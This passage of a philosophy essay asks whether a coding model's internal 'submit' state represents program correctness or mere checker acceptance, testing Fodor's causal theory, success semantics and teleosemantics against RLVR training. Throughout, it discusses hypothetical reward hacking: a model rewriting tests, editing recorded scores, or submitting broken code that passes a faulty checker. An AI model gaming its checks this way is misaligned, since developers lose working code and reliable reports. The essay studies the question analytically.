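The same argument applies to the model. If accepting verdicts stopped causing S, correct programs would stop causing it too. If a fault made the checker reject working programs, correct programs would no longer cause S, but accepting verdicts still would. Acceptance is therefore the more fundamental cause, and the theory favours the acceptance content. The links could again fail in other ways, but none of these reverses the ranking here, because correctness has no route to S that avoids acceptance. No change could break the link between accepting verdicts and S while correct programs still caused S.

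Acceptance probably meets the robustness condition, which requires that S sometimes have another cause. Correct programs don't satisfy this condition, because they cause S only through an accepting verdict, and according to Fodor a chain of causes is not enough for content if the state never has any other cause. But the model will probably misread a log sooner or later, perhaps by taking "twelve tests found" for "twelve tests passed", and this would cause S without an accepting verdict. The model would not make this mistake if accepting verdicts did not normally cause S, just as a fox would not cause "dog" thoughts if dogs did not.

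The trouble with this argument is that it also applies to causes closer to S than acceptance. The model responds to a message reporting the verdict, and that message is one step closer to S than the verdict itself. If the program that displays results developed a fault, a verdict of acceptance might no longer cause S, but the words "all tests passed" still would. By the same reasoning as before, S represents the presence of those words. The same reasoning could be applied to the numbers that encode the words inside the model. Anyone who wants the theory to show that S is about passing the checker therefore needs a reason to choose the checker over these closer causes, and the example of the retina was meant to show that such a reason is hard to find.

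Fodor replied, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that a person with suitable background beliefs can recognise a cow from almost any glimpse, sound or smell, so nobody could complete the list of stimulations that might lead to the thought. He held that a basic symbol cannot refer to an open-ended list of alternatives, so "cow" has to refer to cows. Boghossian sees room for doubt about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute both of Fodor's reasons for denying that symbols mean sensory stimulations.

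Suppose the coding model also has several routes to S. Besides running the original checker, it can run a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data) and compare its draft's output with that of a slow but trusted program. A favourable report from any of the three is enough to cause S. If the original checker's verdicts stopped causing S, correct programs would still cause it through the other two. The link from correctness to S then doesn't depend on acceptance by that checker, so the argument for the acceptance content fails.

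This does not yet support correctness as the content of S. "Passes at least one of the three" is a short, closed list, so Fodor's objection to open lists does not exclude it. If passing at least one of the checks stopped causing S, correct programs could no longer cause it. But faults in all three checks could stop correct programs from causing S even though a favourable report would still cause it. The theory therefore gives S the content "passes at least one of the three", which is still an acceptance content, with more checkers in it. To use Fodor's reply, we would need a model with no fixed limit on its ways of checking. It might write new tests, work through the code by hand, or ask another model to read it.

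Even then, there may be no link on which all the others depend. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of dogs. If dogs stopped producing any of their usual sights and sounds, they would no longer cause the thought, but each sight and sound still would. Any one sight or sound could also stop causing the thought without affecting the link from dogs or the links from the other sights and sounds. Likewise, favourable reports from the model's many checks could each go on causing S after all of them had stopped tracking correctness, and correctness could go on causing S after the model had lost any one check. In that case, no property meets the third condition.

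Fodor might answer that the model would stop trusting a check once it found that the check had nothing to do with correctness. But the model might instead stop trusting a check once it found that the check did not predict the verdict of the checker that decides the reward. Within the limits on training, a favourable report from the type checker is equally good evidence that a program is correct and that the rewarding checker will accept it. Even if the many routes to S lead back to a single distant cause, we still have to say whether that cause is correctness or the checker's acceptance, and training supports both equally.

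### Bugs, tampering and direct intervention

Checker failures seem well suited to this theory because each breaks a causal link. Where the model reads the checker's results first, these failures break the chain between a working program and S at successive points.

| What goes wrong | No longer a cause of S | Still a cause of S |
|---|---|---|
| A bug makes the checker reject working programs | Being correct | Passing the original rule |
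| Someone rewrites the tests | Passing the original rule | The current checker's verdict |
| Someone forges the displayed results | The current checker's verdict | The displayed message |

Bugs favour acceptance over correctness here, but by the same reasoning, tampering with the tests favours the current checker over the original rule, and a forged display favours the message over both. Editing the record of scores breaks no link in this chain, because the record is not on the path from the draft to S. If the model consulted its score before S formed, the score would be another stage in the chain, and the same argument would apply to it.

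Where S forms before any check, the effect of a bug depends on why the faulty case causes S. Suppose the developers have lifted the length limit, and a broken draft of 12,000 characters causes S because the code looks right. S would have occurred even if someone had repaired the length fault the day before. As with the fox mistaken for a dog, the draft causes S only because it resembles ordinary good programs. Those programs are both correct and acceptable, so the case does not help us choose between the two contents.

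Suppose instead that the draft causes S because of its length, but would not if the model had learned of the repair. Then long broken drafts cause S only because drafts that pass the checker do, and this link does not depend on correctness. This favours acceptance. Similarly, a short broken draft might cause S because the model plans to rewrite the tests, which would favour passing the current checker, or because it plans to edit the scores, which would favour the recorded reward. Any of these findings would be informative about a model. But the limits on training prevented rewards from teaching the model to produce S in response to these exploits, so we would have to find out whether it does.

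The third condition faces a more general difficulty, which the encyclopedia entry credits to a 1994 paper by Adams and Aizawa. A drug or a well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain state directly. Dogs have nothing to do with how an electrode works, so the link from the electrode to the state does not depend on the link from dogs. If such causes count, hardly any state meets the condition. In *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993), Adams and Aizawa argued that Fodor's theory can survive Block's objection but not what they call the Pathologies Problem.

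Such interventions are routine in language models. Researchers can change the numbers that make up a model's internal state while it runs, and anyone who had located S could switch it on with no draft present. The intervention would cause S whether or not correct or accepted programs did.

Fodor's wording offers a partial defence, since the third condition covers only things that actually cause S, and perhaps nobody has ever switched S on directly in this model. But then a single experiment that did so would leave S without any content the theory could certify, even if the researcher restored the model exactly afterwards. A defender could instead exclude causes that bypass the model's ordinary processing. Faults in the displayed results would still count, because the model reads them in the usual way, but direct changes to its internal numbers would not. However, it is harder to define ordinary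 processing without mentioning what the states involved represent, as Fodor needs to do. Without such a definition, the objection applies to acceptance as much as to correctness, and the theory cannot settle what S represents even in the model that reads the checker's results.

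## Success semantics: what would make the action succeed

Fodor looked for a state's content among its causes. In success semantics, content depends on what the state leads an agent to do, and a belief is true in whatever conditions would make the resulting actions succeed. S leads the coding model to submit its draft, so on this view the content of S depends on what would make a submission succeed.

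The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar (central passage quoted in Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*). Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. He meant this only for simple beliefs, not those that people consciously put into words. This restriction does not exclude S, because S leads the model to submit a draft whether or not the model writes anything about the draft's merits.

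We can easily judge what is useful to a chicken, because poison harms it whatever it wants. What is useful to a model is much less clear. Submitting the broken 12,000-character program succeeds if the aim is to get past the checker and fails if the aim is to deliver working code.

### Beliefs, desires and a circle

In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte extended Ramsey's idea to all beliefs, and a year later he added an account of desires. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, examines the two principles at the centre of the theory, which are roughly these:

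1. A belief is true in the condition that would guarantee that the actions it causes fulfil the desires behind them.
2. A desire is fulfilled by the outcome that its actions would be sure to produce if the beliefs behind them were true.

Suppose someone wants bread, believes that the nearest shop is a bakery, and walks there. The walk will get them bread if the shop is a bakery, so the belief represents the shop as a bakery. But this explanation assumes that the person wants bread, and the second principle explains what a person wants in terms of what they believe.

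The coding model shows why the circle matters. Suppose that S and a motivating state, M, together cause the model to submit a draft. We could take S to represent the draft as correct and M to be a desire to submit correct programs. Or we could take S to represent the draft as passing the checker and M to be a desire to submit programs that pass. Each pair satisfies both principles, even after the developers lift the limits on training.

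The principles do exclude mixed pairs. If S meant "this output is correct" and M were a desire to pass the checker, submitting the working 7,000-character program would fail even though the belief behind it was true. If S meant "this output passes the checker" and M were a desire for correct programs, submitting the broken 12,000-character program would fail in the same way. So we can infer from the cases that training blocked that S and M must match, but not which matching pair the model has.

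S might also lead to other actions, such as building the finished function into a larger program. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, compares finding the truth conditions of beliefs to solving simultaneous equations, since most beliefs contribute to many actions and each action adds a constraint. Even if the larger program works only when the function does, whether this action favours correctness depends on the desire behind it. The model may want the larger program to work, or it may only want it to pass the tests for larger programs.

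The philosophers Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel think the circle is harmless if we have independent evidence about either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad objects that this would turn success semantics into a method for working out what someone believes, whereas it was meant to explain what makes a state a belief with that content. The objection seems right. Independent evidence is also hard to get in the model's case, because the training record fits both pairs.

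### What removes a desire and reinforces the action

Whyte tried to avoid this problem by explaining some desires, which he called "basic", without mentioning beliefs. He started from Bertrand Russell's observation that a desire tends to go away once its object arrives. But as Chandler (2006) notes in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, a glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, and nobody would conclude that the desire was for sour milk. Whyte therefore added that the outcome must reinforce the behaviour that led to it. If going to the fridge for chocolate ends my desire for chocolate, I become more likely to go to the fridge the next time I want chocolate, whereas sour milk does not reinforce the behaviour that led me to drink it.

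The principle requires only that the outcome would remove the desire and reinforce the behaviour, even if the reinforcement never happens. This makes it look well suited to our problem, because we can ask what would happen in the cases that training blocked. It is a counterfactual about training, and not only about the program or the finished model.

With the limits off, training would reinforce the broken program of 12,000 characters but not the working one of 7,000, so correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for reinforcement. Acceptance by the original rule stops matching reinforcement once the model can rewrite the tests, and acceptance by the current checker stops matching it once the model can edit the scores. Only the recorded reward matches reinforcement in every case. If we set aside whether M goes away, the simple principle therefore implies that M is a desire for a passing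 number on the record.

Even this is too generous to the principle if we take it literally. Under the scoring formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, none of the sixteen answers gains anything when all of them pass. The outcome that strictly meets Whyte's condition would then be "earns a reward when some other attempt at the same question does not", which is an odd desire to attribute to a model. Whyte could reply that a passing score tends to reinforce what led to it, and that a group in which every answer passes merely prevents this tendency from having its usual effect. That reply is reasonable, but it already involves choosing which circumstances count.

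Whyte saw that his simple principle gave wrong results for people too. Suppose a woman wants to eat real cherries, perhaps because she thinks they are healthier, but can't tell them from good imitations. Eating imitation cherries would end her desire and make her more likely to return to the same seller. The principle therefore implies that she wanted "cherries or imitation cherries", and that she got what she wanted. The imitation cherries correspond to a wrong output that passes the checker.

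He also described the reverse case. A woman wants to have cherries, and someone slips some into her handbag while she is looking elsewhere. Her desire is fulfilled, but because she never notices, nothing she did becomes more likely. A correct output that the checker rejects is similar, except that the algorithm makes that output less likely if other answers in the group pass.

Shojaeenejad adds an example even closer to a recorded reward. An investor sends money to a fraudulent service and watches the numbers on a screen go up. The rising numbers quiet the investor's desire for more money, at least for a while, and encourage the investor to send more. We would say that the investor wants money and has been fooled. To say the same of the model, we would need a reason to think it wants something other than the number.

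### Whose perception has to improve?

Whyte responded to the imitation cherries by arguing that a basic desire is for what would satisfy and reinforce under normal conditions. By this he meant that the outcome must go on removing the desire and reinforcing the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. With a sharper sense of taste, the woman would notice that the cherries were imitations, and they would no longer satisfy her. With better eyesight or hearing, she would have noticed the cherries going into her bag. He could not define normal conditions as those in which satisfaction and fulfilment coincide, because fulfilment is what he was trying to explain, or as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be usual.

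The amendment does not cover every case. Shojaeenejad describes someone who wants cherries and is paralysed while an outside force makes her chew and swallow some. She gets what she wanted, but she has done nothing that could be reinforced, and better perception would not change that.

To apply the amendment to the coding model, we have to decide whether the model or the checker should improve. This question does not come up for people, because a person's senses both inform her and affect what reinforces her behaviour. In RLVR, the model writes the program, but the checker makes the distinctions that control reinforcement.

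Suppose the model improves and can now tell that its 12,000-character program is broken. It might not submit the program, but if it did, the checker would still accept it and the algorithm would still reinforce the submission. The model's better judgement would not change the score of the working 7,000-character program either. Reinforcement would still depend on the recorded scores, however perceptive the model became, so the amendment would leave the result of the simple principle unchanged.

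There is a case for improving the checker instead, since it plays the role that taste plays in Whyte's example. A better checker would reject the broken program and accept the working one. This would exclude the original rule as the content of M, because the broken program satisfies that rule but would no longer earn reward. It would not exclude acceptance by whichever checker is in use. Whyte introduced the amendment to separate what someone wants from its imitations, but here it brings acceptance closer to correctness, and with a perfect checker the two would coincide again. A better checker also wouldn't prevent anyone from editing the scores, so the recorded reward would remain a possible content of M unless we made the record more secure too.

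The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2007 that the amendment is circular for people as well, because to decide what counts as an improvement in my perception, we must already assume something about what I want. One reply is that improvement can simply mean being able to detect more differences in the world, which makes no mention of desires. Shojaeenejad considers this reply but still sides with Hattiangadi. What I would do if I could perceive microscopic events is irrelevant to my desire for cherries. The relevant improvement is the ability to tell cherries from imitations, and we can pick it out only because we know that the desire is for cherries. A large enough improvement might also change what I want. With a more refined palate, I might come to care only for one variety of cherry, but that would not show that I had never wanted the others.

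Hattiangadi's charge has more force when the checker improves. When a person learns to taste the difference between real and imitation cherries, the imitations may stop satisfying her without anyone deciding that they should. But a checker that could detect more differences between programs would still apply the same rule. It might now register running time, variable names and whether the code works, but somebody would have to decide which of these should affect the verdict. The developers would pick the last, because they want working code. This avoids strict circularity, since it presupposes the developers' desires and not the model's. But two teams with different aims could then give different contents to identical copies of one model.

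### Motives for internal states

Shojaeenejad keeps Whyte's simple principle but restricts the desires to which it applies. A desire for cherries is not basic enough, because whether it goes away depends on whether the person believes she has cherries. A desire for a cherry-like taste is basic enough, because anything that produces the taste, including imitation cherries, really fulfils it. An infant with no beliefs about its own desires can have such a desire, and so can an adult who thinks only real cherries will do. Shojaeenejad calls these desires "immediate" and argues that they must be for states of the agent itself, because whatever does the reinforcing has to detect the outcome directly, without relying on an outside sign that might be wrong. The states need not be conscious experiences.

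The theory then builds up from the simplest beliefs, which get their content from the conditions in which they would help to fulfil immediate desires. For example, the belief that the juice in the fridge has a cherry-like taste leads someone who wants that taste to drink it, and drinking it will fulfil the desire if the belief is true. These beliefs give content to further desires, such as a desire to keep that kind of juice in the fridge, and those desires give content to further beliefs.

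For a model trained on a recorded number, the obvious counterpart to the taste is the number itself, because the training algorithm uses the recorded number directly to reinforce a submission. If the most basic motive is for that number to be a passing one, S represents that submitting the draft will produce a passing number. S would then be true of a broken program if the model was about to edit the scores.

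However, the recorded number is not obviously an internal state of the model. It usually belongs to the training program, and the model need never receive it as an input. We could count the model and the training program together as one agent, which would make the number internal and the argument valid, but developers do not deploy that larger agent. If we count only the network, the number is external, and we would have to find some state of the network that does the reinforcing. RLVR does not require such a state to exist. Without one, the proposal might give the model no immediate desires, and S would get no content from them.

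Suppose we do accept the larger agent. Under the proposal, an agent can come to want real cherries and not just their taste, but only if it represents what causes the taste. Similarly, a model that wanted correct programs would have to represent the different possible causes of a passing number, such as working code, a fault in the checker or an edited record. Højmark and colleagues found models that reason explicitly about graders, so some models may well represent such differences. But training with the limits in place gives them no particular reason to care about these differences.

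A dilemma that Chandler poses for Whyte also casts doubt on whether the theory can be built up from basic desires in this way. Suppose we know the content of one basic desire and use it to find the content of the beliefs that combine with it. If those beliefs never combine with any other desire, they cannot help us find the content of another. If they do, we needed to know the content of those other desires before we could find the content of the beliefs, because Whyte's principle covers every desire with which a belief can combine.

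Shojaeenejad's version avoids the dilemma by letting immediate desires alone determine the content of the simplest beliefs. The drawback for the coding model is that if the recorded reward alone determines what S represents, S is about reward from the start. If the model later developed a desire for working code and also used S to decide when to submit, that desire could not change what S represents.

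### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that true beliefs do not guarantee success, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Someone with no false beliefs may still fail because she is ignorant of an obstacle. For example, she may know that there are biscuits in the kitchen cupboard but fail to get any because the cupboard is locked and it never occurred to her that it might be.

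Whyte responds that anyone who acts also believes nothing will get in the way. The locked door makes this belief false, so the failure is due to a false belief. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If this is a belief people need in order to be motivated, there is no reason to think they have it, because not believing there is an obstacle is different from believing there is none. People also often act when they think they have only a chance of success. If it is instead whatever further belief would guarantee success if true, Whyte's claim becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

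Dokic and Engel suggest that the beliefs about obstacles are implicit. Someone who drinks from a flask has probably never considered whether it has a hole, but her success in drinking puts her in a position to know that it has none. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this helps only when the action succeeds, whereas the difficult cases are the failures. Someone whose flask has leaked is not in a position to know that it has no hole. To explain the failure, Dokic and Engel would need a false implicit belief, which their account does not supply.

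This objection makes the mixed pairs possible again. Suppose again that S means "this output is correct" and M is a desire to pass the checker. The working program of 7,000 characters seemed to exclude this combination, because the submission fails even though S is true. But if unforeseen obstacles can defeat actions based on true beliefs, the fault in the checker may be one of them, like the lock on the cupboard. The broken program of 12,000 characters would then be a lucky success based on a false belief, which everyone in this debate allows. A model could then represent its drafts as correct while caring only about passing. Someone who prefers the acceptance content will answer that the checker's behaviour is part of what S represents, so the fault makes S false. Success semantics needs a way to distinguish the conditions that belong to a belief's content from those that are only the absence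 of obstacles.

The natural way to separate them is to compare different actions that the same belief causes. González de Prado Salas uses the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Rotten pasta would spoil an attempt to cook with the water but not an attempt to calibrate a thermometer with it, while enough salt would spoil only the calibration. But very low pressure would spoil both, and it is always possible to think of another obstacle that two actions share. The fewer uses an agent has for a belief, the fewer comparisons we can make. If S only ever leads the model to submit drafts to one checker, every action based on S is exposed to the same faults, and no comparison will separate those faults from the content of S.

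Nanay gives up the claim that true beliefs guarantee success and limits the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide an action. His example is throwing a ball at a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. After some practice the throws go in, and when the goggles come off they miss again. The thrower's beliefs about where the basket is have not changed, so something other than a belief must be guiding the arm. According to Nanay, the content of a pragmatic representation is the condition that makes the action more likely to succeed, whatever else is in the agent's mind.

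González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions raise the probability of success. When a frog in the northern hemisphere shoots its tongue at a fly, it is more likely to succeed if the fly is also in the northern hemisphere. It is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of where the frog aims than if the fly is somewhere else in the universe, since a gust of wind might deflect the tongue. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because that condition would include the absence of wind, falling leaves and every other obstacle.

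The same difficulty arises for S. Suppose that, once the limits are gone, the model writes 1,000 programs, of which 850 are correct. The checker accepts 800 of the correct ones and 30 of the 150 wrong ones. If success means passing, a correct program succeeds about 94% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so correctness raises the probability of success. If success means delivering working code, an accepted program succeeds about 96% of the time and a rejected one about 29% of the time, so acceptance raises it too. Each condition therefore meets Nanay's test even when the other defines success. If we choose the condition that raises the probability most, we get back the definition of success we started with.

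Nanay's reply to another objection suggests a different answer. Cary Grant's real name was Archibald Leach, so a woman who wants to slap Grant would move her hand just as she would to slap Leach. Nanay concedes that the state guiding her hand represents where the man's face is and how far away, but not who he is. By the same reasoning, a state that guides the act of submitting might represent only the features of a draft that the model responds to, and not correctness or acceptance. This may be the most plausible result for a very simple model. But if S is also sensitive to the model's other information about the draft, it is more like a belief, and Nanay does not offer an account of beliefs.

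### When the rewards stop

Whyte's account of basic desires also assumes that a desire goes away when it gets its object. Papineau doubts that this is true even of people, since eating salted peanuts tends to increase the desire for them. Whyte replies that in such cases the old desire has gone and a new one has replaced it. In the coding model, success need not remove anything that failure would leave in place. The episode ends and the next task begins whether or not the checker accepts the model's answer, and whatever inclines the model to submit programs remains in the weights.

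A model that works through a task in many steps fits Whyte's picture more closely. It runs the tests, revises the draft and stops when a message reports that all the tests have passed. Its disposition to revise does go away, but the message is what removes it, and a forged message would have the same effect. Whyte's amendment is more relevant here, because the model's own ability to tell working programs from broken ones now matters. If the model could detect that a program was broken despite the message, it might keep revising, or it might stop anyway.

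Papineau also doubts that success always reinforces the means, because years of buying chocolate at the corner shop have not given him a desire to visit the shop for its own sake. This is less damaging to Whyte than it looks, because Whyte requires only that the visits become more likely when Papineau wants chocolate. Deployed models pose a more basic difficulty, because developers commonly freeze their weights, and the outcome of one task can then change a model's behaviour on later tasks only through what it keeps in its notes or context.

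Whyte could reply that reinforcement need not actually happen, as long as the outcome would reinforce the behaviour if training resumed. But training could resume with the old checker, a repaired one or human judges, and each would reinforce different submissions. It is fairly clear what would reinforce a person's behaviour, because she has her own means of learning, but a frozen model has none until somebody attaches one. If two companies held copies of the same weights and planned to train them further with different checkers, the copies would already have different desires. One could avoid this by specifying the checker that was in place when the weights took shape, but then the content of M would depend on the model's history, which Whyte had hoped to leave out of his account.

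## Teleosemantics: what training selected for

Teleosemantics explains content by appeal to history, which Whyte hoped to avoid. It holds that a state gets its content from the functions that past selection or learning gave it. To find the content of S, we would ask what training selected S for.

"Function" here means what it means in "the heart's function is to pump blood." Hearts also make a thumping sound, but natural selection preserved them because pumping kept animals alive, and the sound is a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most teleosemanticists hold that a thing's function is whatever things of its kind did that led selection to preserve them. On this view, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Likewise, a state can have the function of corresponding to some condition and fail to correspond to it,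 which makes error possible.

Natural selection did not produce S, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory which grounds content solely in evolutionary history will struggle with language models. Most versions of teleosemantics are broader. David Papineau appeals to learning as well as evolution, and Fred Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if it never copies them. Training fits this description because it strengthens some of a model's ways of answering and weakens others according to how the answers score. If S led the model to submit drafts that scored well, and the algorithm strengthened S as a result, then S has a function, though it is harder to say which one.

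### What the user of a state needs

Millikan and Papineau both distinguish the mechanism that produces a state from the "consumer" that responds to it, and they hold that what the consumer needs determines the state's content. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which is useful only if there is an eagle about. The call therefore means "eagle", and it would still mean this if callers regularly gave it in response to clouds and low-flying aeroplanes.

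Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. R then represents the condition C that ensures B will bring about E. This looks much like success semantics, but here a history of selection determines the end, so we can say what the agent believes without first knowing what it wants.

Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves nearby, and its prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. Millikan would say that the prey-catching system's function is to feed the frog, and that it can do this the way its ancestors did only if the signal corresponds to food. The signal therefore means something like "frog food here". Millikan calls the conditions that help explain how the ancestral systems performed their function "Normal", with a capital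 letter, to distinguish them from conditions that are merely common.

In the coding model, the producer is whatever assesses the draft and the consumer is whatever submits it. Training strengthened the tendency to submit when S occurred because those submissions went well. All of them were correct and passed the checker, so the theory needs a further way to determine which of these two facts S had to correspond to.

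### What the producer can respond to

Karen Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces the state. On her theory, if a sensory system has the function of producing a state in response to something, the state represents that thing. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things and not to their nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that swallows a pellet has seen the pellet accurately.

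Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show how far the two approaches can differ. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state that red things cause. They like being in this state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, even though living kimu may never have met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the state is about red. Millikan accepts the result and replies that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it.

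If S forms before any check, a model that has never received any information about its checker is in the same position as the kimu. If passing the checker explains why training strengthened S, a consumer-based theory might imply that S represents drafts as passing, although nothing inside the model is sensitive to the checker as opposed to the drafts. Neander's theory would rule this out and would more naturally imply that S represents the features of drafts that cause S, such as code that handles an empty list properly.

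Neander's approach does give correctness one small advantage over acceptance. The prompt usually includes the task's specification but not the checker's program. A model can therefore compare its draft with the specification and respond to whether they match, but it can pick up the checker's rule only through the effects of past rewards on its weights. If it traces its code line by line, it may be sensitive to something close to correctness. The size of this advantage depends on how the particular model works, and a model that relies on superficial signs of good code would be sensitive to neither correctness nor acceptance.

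The result is different when the model reads the checker's verdict before S forms. In that case, Fodor's theory favours the displayed message as the content of S. Neander added a condition that favours a more distant cause. A frog's visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the object. Similarly, the model responds to the message as a means of responding to the verdict, so the condition favours the verdict as the content of S. We could conclude that S is about correctness only if we knew that training selected the response to verdicts as a means of responding to working programs, which is the point in dispute.

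### Fodor's frog

Fodor thought that selection could never settle such disputes. He supposed that the flies in the frog's surroundings were exactly the small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies would then have helped frogs just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and nothing in the history of frogs makes one description better. If content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it.

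The usual reply relies on a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in 1984 between selection *of* and selection *for*. Sober's example was a toy containing a series of sieves and balls of several sizes. Shaking it brings only the smallest balls to the bottom. These happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Every ball that reaches the bottom is both small and green, but only its size explains why it got there.

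Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea in applying similar reasoning to frogs. Frogs snap at little black flying things, but they kept the habit because those things tended to be flies, or at least nutritious. A fly's dark colour doesn't benefit a frog that has already swallowed it. Likewise, the explanation of why the listening monkeys survived involves eagles, not the clouds that resemble them. Selection can therefore distinguish properties that always occur together, provided only one of them contributed to survival.

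### The reply applied to a rewarded model

The training algorithm suggests that this reply favours acceptance, with correctness as the look-alike. In the earlier group of sixteen answers, the checker accepted four, each with an advantage of about 1.7. One of the four is a working program. If the checker had rejected it even though it worked, the group would have contained only three accepted answers, and this program's advantage would have been about −0.5, so the algorithm would have made it less probable. If the checker had accepted the program even though it did not work, its advantage would still have been about 1.7, and every parameter would have changed exactly as it did.

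Changing acceptance while holding correctness fixed therefore changes the update, but changing correctness while holding acceptance fixed does not. Nutrition played the same role in the frog's history as acceptance does here. Food of another colour would still have fed a frog that caught it, and a dark moving pellet would not. By the reasoning that favoured flies over dark specks, training selected S for leading to accepted submissions, and correctness only accompanied acceptance, like the green of the balls.

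But the same reasoning, like Whyte's simple principle, leads past acceptance to the recorded number, because acceptance is also irrelevant once that number is held fixed.

The test must be flawed, because it gives absurd results in biology. Neander described a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health and their chances of reproducing. If we hold the number of surviving offspring fixed, changes in oxygen uptake have no effect on which genes spread. By the test, haemoglobin would then have no function except reproduction, and the heart and the eye would have that same function. But each step in the antelopes' history contributed to the outcome, so selection can depend on an earlier step even if that step makes no difference once a later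 one is held fixed. Correctness may likewise have contributed to the rewards by leading to acceptance.

To choose among the steps, Papineau proposes that a component's specific function is its most immediate effect at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump, so it has still performed its function if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. One could similarly say that S's function is to contribute working programs and the checker's is to accept them, so when the checker rejects the working program of 7,000 characters, the checker has failed.

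I doubt that this settles the matter, because the heart and lungs are parts of one body that selection shaped together. Training changed the model but not the checker, so the checker is more like the frog's surroundings, which have no function to fail at, than like its lungs. And if we want the most immediate effect of S, submitting a draft with certain features comes before submitting one that works.

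When we changed acceptance and correctness separately, we imagined two counterfactual cases. Within the limits on training, both require a different checker, because the actual one made no mistakes there. With Sober's toy, we can separate size from colour without changing the sieves: we imagine a small red ball, and it falls through. To keep the actual checker, we would have to imagine a program of 12,000 characters and remove the length limit, which was just as much a part of the apparatus.

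Someone who favours correctness can suppose more simply that the program had contained a mistake. The checker would then have rejected it and the update would have been different, so correctness did affect what training strengthened. This counterfactual is as true as the others and departs less from what happened, but it does not separate the two properties, because it changes both. We can separate them only by supposing that the checker was faulty or that the program was longer, and the history of the run gives no reason to suppose either rather than leave everything as it was.

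### Normal conditions and the case for correctness

Millikan's theory offers a better defence of correctness, because it makes content depend on how a consumer achieved its effect. Even if S has the function of getting drafts accepted, it doesn't follow that S represents drafts as acceptable. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog, but the signal does not mean "the frog is about to be fed". It represents the condition that explained how past frogs got fed. Past drafts were apparently accepted because they worked. The program computed the right values, which matched those in the tests, so the checker accepted it. S would therefore represent drafts as correct, even if training selected it for getting them accepted.

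Bugs, tampering and escape play no part in this explanation, because no draft in training passed as a result of the length fault, a rewritten test or an edited score. When the broken program of 12,000 characters passes in deployment, S has led to success in an abnormal way, much as in Papineau's example of a thirsty monkey that sets out for a stream it believes to be full. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool halfway there, so it gets its drink even though its belief is false. It would not matter if most long programs that passed were broken, since something can have a function it rarely performs. Fertilisation is the function of sperm, although nearly all sperm die without fertilising anything.

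On one reading of Millikan, S does not mean "correct and short", even though every draft that succeeded was shorter than 4,000 characters. Critics have asked why, on her theory, a frog's signal does not also represent oxygen, since no frog has ever caught anything without oxygen in the air. Several of her interpreters answer that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, and oxygen was present whether or not the signal occurred. The length limit was also in force whether or not S occurred, so it is a background condition too. This answer does not separate correctness from acceptance, since both were present when S did its work and mostly absent when S was absent.

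The acceptance content has two defences against Millikan's argument. The first is that an explanation of the past successes may not need to mention correctness. The Fibonacci checker tests only three inputs, so a function's value for 7 makes no difference to the verdict. The running example requires tests thorough enough to catch every faulty program within the limits, but even then each acceptance depends only on how the program behaved on the inputs tested. "Gives the expected values on the tests" would then be enough to explain the past successes, and it is closer to acceptance than to correctness. I think this objection is serious when one fixed set of tests decides the reward. It is weaker when the checker draws new inputs for every attempt, because a program's general correctness then explains why it keeps passing on different inputs.

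The other defence is that Millikan does not always prefer the deeper explanation. Flies nourish frogs because they contain protein, yet Millikan takes the frog's content to be food, not protein. "Food" covers everything that fed frogs in the past, whatever it was made of. Similarly, "would pass the checker" and "correct" both cover everything that earned a reward. A defender of correctness can answer that "would pass" explains passing about as well as a sleeping pill's power to cause sleep explains sleep. That answer seems right if "would pass" refers only to a disposition. It is less convincing if the phrase refers to the checker's actual rule, including its stored values and treatment of long programs, because that rule does explain the verdicts.

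Further training could also change the function. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function, so some philosophers count only recent selection. If the developers resumed training without the length limit, long broken programs would earn rewards and become part of the history that explains why the model still has S. The case for correctness would then lose one of its premises, perhaps well before the model's behaviour on short programs changed.

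### Selection beyond the training run

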